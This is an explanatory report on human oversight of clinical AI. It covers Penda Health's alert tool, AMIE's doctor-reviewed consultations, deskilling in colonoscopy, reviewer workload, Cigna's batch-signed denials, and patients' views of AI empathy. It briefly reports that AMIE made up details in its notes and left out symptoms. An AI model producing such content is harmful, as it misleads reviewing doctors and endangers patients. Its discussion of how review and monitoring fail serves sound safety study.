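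The tool did not work well at first. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, but clinicians initially still left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded its alerts without showing them.

Penda found several reasons for this. Some alerts arrived too slowly, and others recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. In an early design, the software ran its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the warning came too late.

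Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the thresholds. Managers coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, before most of this work, and could have been due to chance. A hospital that buys similar software without doing this work can't count on getting Penda's results.

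A safety net also can't help with mistakes it doesn't detect. Among visits where AI Consult's final rating for treatment was green, the reviewing doctors still found a treatment error in 34%. For diagnosis, the figure was 21%. Some of these were probably differences of opinion, but a green rating clearly didn't mean that the care was right. The tool also had access only to what the clinician had typed. If she missed a child's stiff neck, the record wouldn't mention it.

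The clinician does the whole visit herself, so this arrangement saves her little time. It is a better fit for clinics that want to improve care than for those short of clinicians.

### AI first, with a doctor's approval

Google's experimental system AMIE interviews patients by text. A more restricted version, "guardrailed" AMIE, takes a patient's history but withholds any diagnosis or treatment advice until a doctor has reviewed the case. A second AI agent checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. The doctor can review the case later, so she doesn't have to be available during the interview.

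*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this version on 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. Reviewing doctors saw the full transcript, a structured note with AMIE's diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. They could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The review took about 40% less time than doctors had spent on complete consultations by text in an earlier study.

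The reviewing doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Other doctors rated the diagnoses before and after the edits, and found that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. When the reviewing doctors edited the work of early-career doctors, they improved the diagnosis in 12 cases. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, since AMIE's leading diagnosis was right 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors.

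The review did have benefits that the diagnosis score doesn't measure. The doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up plans. They had no training in this unfamiliar task, and Vedadi and colleagues think better training and a better screen would improve the results, which is plausible but untested.

AMIE's failures to ask relevant questions were harder to fix. Each scenario came with ten questions about warning signs, and AMIE covered 64% of them on average. Both comparison groups of clinicians covered fewer, and a good doctor wouldn't ask all ten. Still, a reviewer reading a fluent, complete-looking transcript may not notice a missing question. If she does, she needs a quick way to ask the patient, and the doctors in the study complained that the screen gave them too few ways to do so.

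AMIE has since talked to real patients, under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 adults up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A doctor watched every conversation live by screen sharing, could interrupt, and spoke to the patient afterwards.

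The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. On three occasions they added information, such as when to seek emergency care, or corrected AMIE when it referred to a past operation as a future one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice matched it in 56%. However, in 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The doctors who made many of those diagnoses had received AMIE's list before the visit, so its influence may explain some of the agreement.

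The study excluded mental health complaints, known pregnancies and people who needed emergency care, and its 100 conversations are too few to rule out a serious problem that occurs in 2% or 3% of conversations. Live supervision also takes up the time an AI interviewer is supposed to save, because a doctor has to sit through the whole conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe slightly looser supervision at the health company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. This puts the doctor on the loop, so the patient may read a bad answer before the doctor reviews it.

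In the Boston study, the doctor seeing the patient was supposed to read AMIE's summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they reported that they had no chance to read it. The patients were safe because the doctor was going to see them anyway. If the doctor's review had been the only check, either those patients would have waited or someone would have approved the advice unread.

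### Designing the review step

The benefit of a second look depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of cancers will be missed by both. If the radiologist accepts every all-clear from the AI, together they will miss 10%, and her review adds nothing. Real figures would fall between these, because a faint cancer is hard for both to see.

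People and AI seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Of the 95 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and 8 by the AI. Seven of the AI's misses were masses, while about half of those that people missed were subtler signs, such as an area denser than the same part of the other breast. Several people read each case, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

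The simplest way to protect this independence is to have the clinician record a first impression before she sees the AI's. MASAI and PRAIM did this only in part. They hid the marks and alerts but showed the risk score or the normal tag. ScreenTrustCAD went further. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, its radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

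A first impression takes time, though, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues it made little difference to clinicians' scores. It probably matters most when the AI is wrong but convincing. A clinic could require a first impression only for high-risk drugs or for a random share of cases.

The reviewer also needs to see the original evidence. In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly because of that omission, rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sensible. Her best chance of catching the mistake was to read the transcript. For a lisinopril renewal, the screen should show the potassium result itself, with its date and source. More explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for this evidence, since citations in the dermatology experiment seemed to make wrong answers more persuasive.

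*Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* (Rahmim, Bayasi et al., 2026) argues that doctors add more when they can question an AI system's output than when they can only accept or override it. It also argues that the software should show how uncertain its output is for each case, so that doctors know where a closer look is most likely to help. This is an opinion paper, but the complaints about AMIE's review screen are consistent with its argument.

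Rejecting an order has to be as easy as approving it. If approving a renewal takes one click and rejecting it means writing a note and phoning the patient, a tired prescriber will approve some that she doubts. She should be able to hold the order, ask the patient one question or pass the case to a colleague without much extra work. Penda's experience shows that timing matters too, because a plan is much easier to change before the patient has heard it.

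Too many warnings make the problem worse. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) recommends concentrating checks on findings where a mistake would be most serious, and using stronger AI models to filter out false alarms before they reach a person. This would save reviewers' attention but would not help with a dangerous case that no model flags.

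To find those cases, someone has to review a random sample of what the AI marked safe, preferably without knowing how the AI marked it. A small sample is enough to detect a breakdown. If an update caused the software to clear one sick patient in every 100 cases it marked safe, an audit of 300 of those cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one. An audit that size would probably miss rare errors, as would Utah's planned monthly samples. At PRAIM's rate of one known cancer per 7,700 normal tags, an audit of 1,000 mammograms tagged normal would have only about a 12% chance of including any, and raising that to 95% would take about 23,000.

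To find rare errors, a clinic has to follow what happens to patients. MASAI could count interval cancers because Sweden registers cancer diagnoses. A service that renews blood pressure drugs would need a similar link to hospital admissions and laboratory results.

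## Can clinicians keep the skill and attention to oversee AI?

Relying on an AI system can make clinicians worse at overseeing it. Those who seldom do a task themselves may lose, or never develop, the skill to notice when it goes wrong, and a long run of correct outputs makes it hard to stay attentive. The evidence on lost skill is mixed so far, but the attention problem is easier to demonstrate because it follows largely from arithmetic.

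### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

The skill needed to take over from a machine fades without use. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when the machine fails. She also needs the most skill then, because something unusual has gone wrong.

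A doctor who takes over from an AI agent also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in without warning knows much less about it. A doctor has a similar problem when an AI agent escalates a case to her, because she hasn't followed the patient and has to work out what happened from the record.

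A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet still asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

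Unlike a control-room operator, who monitors one continuous process, a prescriber sees separate patients, and many clinicians still do plenty of work without AI. Whether using AI erodes their skills has to be tested, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

Deskilling is when clinicians lose the ability to do a task unaided because they rely on a tool. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

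*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

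Because the study was observational, other changes might explain the decline. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this workload could be responsible for the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

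The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Busier clinics or different patients would lower detection whether the AI was on or off, so they fit this pattern at least as well as deskilling does. After adjustment, though, the difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones could be due to chance.

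Later studies have not reproduced the decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not fall, and it improved among doctors who started with high rates. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

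*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The trial can't rule out a meaningful decline, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%.

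The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of looking carefully rather than an ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A lapse in attention would still matter for oversight, because the AI might miss something when the doctor expects it to work.

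*Augmentation or erosion?* calls the evidence of deskilling a "signal", its label for findings that rest on a single study or a weak design. That seems right, since the Polish result is a good reason to measure clinicians' unaided performance, but it is not enough to predict that every specialty will lose its skills.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

"Never-skilling" is the failure to acquire an ability in training because a tool always did the work. Bainbridge described a similar concern in industry, where former manual operators were monitoring the first automated plants but later generations would not have their skills. She argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.

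Direct evidence in medicine is scarce. The closest comes from the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, who had each already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination, almost none of the gain remained after the AI was removed. The AI helped these doctors while they used it, but there is no clear sign that they learned anything lasting from it.

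This doesn't prove that AI stopped them from learning. They already knew the basics, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that trained without AI over the same period. A study without one could easily miss never-skilling, because the trainees would fail to improve rather than get worse.

The Japanese study has the same limitation. Doctors who started with low detection rates showed no significant change in their unaided work over three years, but nobody knows how much they would have improved without AI. The study also left out examinations by novices, the people most at risk.

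If never-skilling occurs, it could seriously weaken human review. In the mammography experiment described earlier, the least experienced radiologists did much worse than the most experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If a hospital's trainees stayed at that lower level, a doctor would still sign off on every decision, but the hospital's doctors would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

### How much attention does review take?

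Even a highly skilled reviewer has limited time. For example, a hospital's AI agent might carry out 3,000 actions a day, such as renewing prescriptions and ordering tests. The numbers here are illustrative, except for the 28% escalation rate, which comes from Doctronic's early results in Utah.

| Arrangement | Cases a clinician sees each day | Minutes per case | Clinician hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
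| Review every action | 3,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Escalate 5% | 150 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Escalate 5%, with harder cases | 150 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Escalate 28% | 840 | 5 | 70 |

Reviewing every case would fill more than twelve eight-hour shifts a day, while reviewing only an escalated 5% would fill fewer than two. The saving depends heavily on how many cases the agent escalates and how long each takes to review. If an escalated case takes five minutes and a routine review takes two, escalating 40% of cases would take as much time as reviewing them all.

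Five minutes may also be too short, because the agent handles the easy cases and leaves the clinician mostly difficult ones, and she has to read up on each patient first. To get the saving, the hospital also has to let 2,850 actions a day take effect without prior approval.

Reviewing every action has a different weakness. If the agent makes one mistake in every 200 actions, a clinician who spends two minutes on each action will see a mistake about once every six hours and 40 minutes. The half-hour limit may not apply directly, because approving orders is more active than watching a display, but it is still hard to stay alert for something that happens about once a shift. If the hospital assigned all 3,000 actions to one clinician for eight hours, she would have less than ten seconds for each.

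### Review in name only at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, reportedly worked much faster than that. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review, compared with 10,000 hours if each request had taken two minutes.

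The process, called PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Former employees said doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 at a time took 10 seconds.

These decisions were about payment, after patients had received care. Cigna told ProPublica that the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care. It also called the claim that its doctors rejected requests without examining them "incorrect". In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". As ProPublica described it, PxDx was much simpler than an AI agent.

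It is still a useful example because a doctor formally approved each denial and apparently added almost nothing. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The doctors therefore had a reason to work fast and would seldom hear that they had been wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

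Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the case is still undecided. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that PxDx had not reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three couldn't sue over its use. According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, the judge also dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to patients, because the insurance plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. As Courthouse News explains, a ruling at this stage doesn't settle whether the accusations are true.

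By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

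### Keeping reviewers skilled and alert

The usual proposals are regular practice without AI, planted test cases, limits on how much each person reviews, and tracking how often reviewers overrule the AI. All are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was unrealistic. It is unclear how much practice clinicians would need. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet unaided detection fell. If deskilling caused the fall, doing nearly half of the work unaided did not prevent it. But the cause may have been workload or different patients, in which case the study doesn't show that the doctors needed extra practice.

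Practising without AI can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about eight of every 100 people examined without AI would leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Clinicians can avoid this problem by practising on stored cases, or by recording a first impression of a real case before they see the AI's answer, so that the patient still gets the AI's help. Simulators are better suited to rare emergencies, although Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

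Planted cases are known errors that a clinic adds to the review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a patient. If one in every 100 cases were planted, a clinician who reviewed 240 a day would see about 50 planted errors in a working month. If she caught 25 of them, her true catch rate would probably be between about 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Telling her afterwards which ones she missed would also give her feedback that ordinary review seldom provides.

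Planting errors could make reviewers distrust the AI, which is why Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to artificially increase a computer's failure rate. A clinic that plants errors would therefore have to count the correct decisions that reviewers reject as well as the errors they catch. The earlier experiments measured how many planted errors doctors caught, but did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert over months.

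If Osmani is right that the heavier workload lowered detection in Poland, the study is weaker evidence of deskilling but better evidence for capping how many cases each doctor handles. A cap would also make hospitals be more honest about staffing. If each clinician could review for no more than four hours a day at two minutes a case, the hospital in the example would need 25 reviewers for its 3,000 actions. If it had only five, it would have to give the agent less to do or openly stop reviewing every case.

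Override rates are easy to collect but, like agreement rates, can't show on their own whether review helps. They are more useful alongside the results of planted cases and the time spent on each decision. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to be reading the file, but a longer average, even two minutes, doesn't prove that they are. Showing people their own figures may also help. It seems to have helped at Penda Health, although other changes happened there at the same time.

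All of this takes staff time and becomes more important as the AI improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators. In the illustrative hospital, escalating 5% of cases instead of reviewing them all saves 87.5 clinician hours a day. A tenth of that time, almost nine hours a day, could go to practice, planted cases and audits to keep the remaining reviewers competent.

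## What is lost when no human is present?

Even if a clinic keeps its reviewers skilled and alert, its patients may still have nobody to talk to. A reviewer who checks an AI system's work from another building keeps human judgement in the patient's care, but isn't with the patient or answerable to them in person.

The loss is hard to measure. In blinded tests, readers usually find AI-written replies to patients more empathetic than doctors' replies. But people tend to value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them, and a person in the room can also feel a lump or sit with a patient overnight.

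### Judgement and presence can come apart

| | Someone is in the room with the patient | Nobody on the clinical staff needs to be there |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides** | An ordinary visit | A doctor gives a prognosis by video |
| **A machine decides** | A nurse carries out a plan that software has set | An AI system renews a prescription |

In an ordinary visit, the doctor usually supplies both judgement and presence. Clinics that use the eye-screening software LumineticsCore already separate the two. The software makes the decision, while a member of staff takes the photographs and can talk to a patient who is frightened by the result.

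A hospital could do the same with an algorithm that sets insulin doses. The nurse who gives the injection might notice that the patient hasn't touched his lunch, and insulin without food can push his glucose too low. If she can't delay the dose, noticing does him little good, and she can't be answerable to him without some power to change what happens next.

If an AI agent renews the woman's lisinopril prescription on its own, she gets neither human judgement nor human presence. If the clinic has a doctor sign each renewal in a back office, a human makes the decision, at least when the doctor reads the case, but the woman still has nobody to tell that she has been halving her tablets. Utah's proposed definition of "meaningful review" leaves the same gap, because a provider could meet it by evaluating an AI system's output for a specific patient without speaking to her.

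Having no human present may be fine for a routine prescription renewal, since many patients would rather get their tablets quickly than discuss them. But a signature shouldn't count as evidence that anyone has been with the patient.

### The doctor on the screen

In March 2019, a machine with a video screen rolled up to the bed of Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. A doctor on the screen told him that he had no lung left to work with and might not get home. CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019) reports that Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear and the machine couldn't get to the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. He died two days after arriving at the hospital.

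The case didn't involve AI. A human doctor made the judgement, and the family already knew that Quintana was dying, but they objected to how he was told. His daughter said that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". A live doctor had delivered it on a screen, which evidently didn't count for her. In *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, the bioethicist Lantos quotes the historian Jeremy Greene on the same point: "Telepresence is not the same thing as presence."

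Kaiser said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations but defended the technology. It said the video visit followed earlier conversations in person and did not deliver the first diagnosis. It also said video lets a small hospital consult a critical care specialist at any hour, and that a nurse or another doctor is always in the room. Accounts of that night differ. MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) cites a CNN report that a nurse was there but stayed silent, while Krasniansky, in *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine*, mentions an allegation that the hospital did not provide this support.

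If the nurse was there, having a person in the room wasn't enough. She could have repeated the news into his good ear or asked whether the family wanted to wait for others to arrive, but perhaps nobody had told her that this was her job.

Steve Pantilat, who led palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that video meetings can be warm and that some in-person conversations lack compassion. That is a fair warning against comparing a bad video call with an ideal bedside visit. But the hospital could have had the specialist give his opinion by video to the staff on site, and let someone who had already met the family break the news.

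### Who sounds more empathetic?

Chatbots can sound caring, which many people once assumed machines would be worst at. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on 195 questions from a public medical forum that volunteer doctors had already answered. Health professionals, who were also co-authors, compared the replies without knowing who had written them. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

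The chatbot's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. One person had splashed bleach in their eye. The doctor replied in three sentences that it sounded like they would be fine, that they should flush the eye, and that they could call Poison Control, and included the number. The chatbot expressed sympathy and explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, though someone in pain might have preferred the shorter one.

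Later studies mostly agree with Ayers and colleagues. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons, and AI scored significantly higher on empathy in 13. The average gap was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. Both exceptions were in dermatology. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average effect, but this review includes some of the same studies, so it is only partly independent.

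The models in these reviews are old, but newer ones seem to keep the advantage. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, raters judged replies by doctors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions from Reddit. The doctors' replies got significantly more negative ratings in every area except the use of references.

All of this evidence is a weaker guide to patients' experience than it sounds. In every comparison that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, observers scored written text, and none of them had asked the questions themselves. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Topol (2026) cites what appears to be the same review as showing that patients reported more empathy in their own conversations with chatbots, but the review doesn't show that. Only two of the 15 studies used clinicians who were answering their own patients and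 had access to their records, so most of the human replies came from people with little reason or opportunity to be personal.

AI's advantage also isn't universal. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested explanations for end-of-life care in intensive care. Among 30 health professionals, about 85% of ratings for doctor-revised AI drafts were high, compared with roughly 43% for doctors alone and 42% for AI alone. In these written scenarios, doctors clearly improved the AI drafts by revising them, which they can't do by approving a draft unread.

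### The same words with a different label

Blinded tests can't show how patients respond when they know whether a human or an AI is replying. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,282 people who described their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants who believed this found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Even when a reply was labelled as human, participants found it less empathetic if they suspected that AI had helped write it.

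The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense, because "I know how hard this is" is partly a statement about the speaker, while a list of foods to avoid before surgery is just as useful whoever wrote it.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) show more clearly, in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, how much the label matters compared with the wording. They gave 1,454 people replies from Ayers and colleagues' study and varied the stated author. Participants imagined that they were the patient and rated empathy from 1 to 5.

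| Who actually wrote the reply | Readers believed it was a physician | Readers believed it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's wording raised scores by about one point, and the physician's name raised them by about a third of a point or less. So readers scored the chatbot's replies higher than the doctors' even when both were correctly labeled. Ruben and colleagues also had trained assistants code the replies without knowing who wrote them. The largest difference was that the doctors' replies seemed more hurried. Chatbots don't face the time pressure that doctors do, and doctors with more time might close some of that gap.

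*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker label effect. In its first experiment, with 641 people, AI-written relationship advice scored 4.13 for quality when readers thought a human had written it and 3.91 when they thought it was AI. The difference fell short of the researchers' standard for statistical significance. But the advice was for an invented friend, while Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles. People probably care more about who is listening when they have just confided something.

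Labelling a message as AI-written may affect what patients do as well as how they feel. Festor and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had helped to write it. If patients with high blood pressure reacted that way to an AI system's messages, the harm from missed tablets might outweigh the benefit of better wording.

### Which tasks do patients want a person for?

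Quintana's daughter objected to video for serious news but said it would have been fine for "normal news." That distinction is sensible, but the experiments have not found that the seriousness of the message makes this difference.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to three imaginary messages, about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. They preferred AI drafts to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human author, and this drop did not vary significantly with how serious the message was.

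In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors who were said to use AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. They rated all three groups as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than doctors described without any mention of AI, and the type of use made no significant difference. They were also a little less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI, even for administration.

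These results suggest a general unease about AI rather than settled views about which tasks need a person. Cavalier and colleagues think patients may not have enough experience yet to distinguish between uses. Their survey is from 2023, and people have used AI much more since. It covered only written messages, and none of the respondents was waiting for a scan result, so it doesn't show whether a patient would accept hearing about a tumour from a machine.

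People have a clearer preference when they want emotional contact, and participants in Rubin and colleagues' experiments consistently chose a human for it. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls the overall pattern a paradox because people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate AI empathy higher or have to wait for a person. The preference makes sense if they want someone to care about them, not just caring words to read.

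The label penalty is a bad reason for clinics to hide their use of AI. If patients are less satisfied when they know who wrote a message, then authorship matters to them, and hiding it takes away information they would use. The penalty was also small in the Duke survey, where 78% of participants were satisfied with replies labelled as AI and 82% with replies labelled as human.

The wording of the disclosure matters too. When Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five versions, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That is accurate if Dr. T. wrote or substantially revised the message, but it wrongly names her as the author if she approved the draft without reading it, as some doctors in the messaging experiment may have done.

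### What can a person in the room do?

Some of the questions Ayers and colleagues used had no good written answer. One man had found a hard lump and was afraid it was cancer. The chatbot correctly told him that nobody could diagnose it without a physical examination, and the doctor told him to make an appointment.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, point out that conversation can wander while a doctor examines a patient or asks routine questions, and that patients may feel cared for because of it. If sensors and questionnaires collected the same facts in advance, the doctor would have better data but one less reason to sit with the patient. Because this conversation was never listed as a task, a clinic that automates the step should decide whether to make time for it elsewhere.

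People in the room sometimes notice things nobody thought to ask about. In *Dr AI will see you now*, Dworkin recalls an operation where he was the anaesthetist. A needle went missing while the patient urgently needed to come off the breathing tube. Dworkin remembered hearing a nurse angrily rip open a suture pack, guessed how far its contents might have flown, and found the needle in a basin of blood and saline. He knew why she was angry because he had seen the surgeon, whom she had been dating, kissing someone else.

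Dworkin's story can't show how often this happens, or how often doctors miss things that a machine would catch. Another of his examples could support the opposite view. A patient denied having used cocaine, which can be dangerous under anaesthesia, until Dworkin warned him that lying could kill him. Dworkin takes this as proof of human intuition. But Charlotte Blease, whose book *Dr Bot* he is reviewing, argues that patients reveal more to AI. If she is right, this patient might have told a machine the truth the first time.

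A person can also share responsibility for a hard choice. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that chatbots can't offer recognition, a philosophical term for two people acknowledging each other as persons. The essay treats recognition as more basic than empathy because honesty and respect for a patient's choices depend on it. When a doctor says "I would stop the treatment, and I will be here tomorrow if it goes badly", part of the statement's value is that she can be held to it. An AI system can produce the same sentence, but it has no licence or reputation at stake and won't lose sleep if the advice was wrong.

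Sparrow and Hatherley add that handing judgement to an AI may weaken presence. If patients think the AI is deciding, they may find it hard to see the doctor as caring for them, however kind she is. A nurse who carries out an algorithm's plan could have the same problem. But patients already trust nurses who carry out doctors' plans, so the problem seems more likely to depend on whether the nurse understands the plan and can get it changed.

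When a patient is dying, there may be no decisions left to make, but a person can still hold his hand, wet his lips or sit with him in silence for an hour. None of this depends on medical judgement, and a family member, nurse or volunteer may do it better than a specialist. It does take someone's time, which hospitals are short of.

### Will AI give doctors more time with patients?

Topol thinks AI can restore the human connection between patients and doctors, if doctors insist on it, by taking over work that keeps them at their keyboards. In his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, he called this AI's greatest opportunity. He repeats the hope in his 2026 essay, where he writes that better relationships need "the gift of time".

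Sparrow and Hatherley replied that hospitals would use the time AI saves to see more patients. Managers can count visits more easily than care, and profit and public pressure for access push them towards more visits. Doctors failed to keep clumsy electronic records out of their clinics. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt they will resist AI any better, and think it may leave doctors with less power and under more surveillance. They also expect doctors to spend some of the saved time checking the AI. Topol concedes that administrators could use AI to shorten visits and calls on clinicians to stand up to them.

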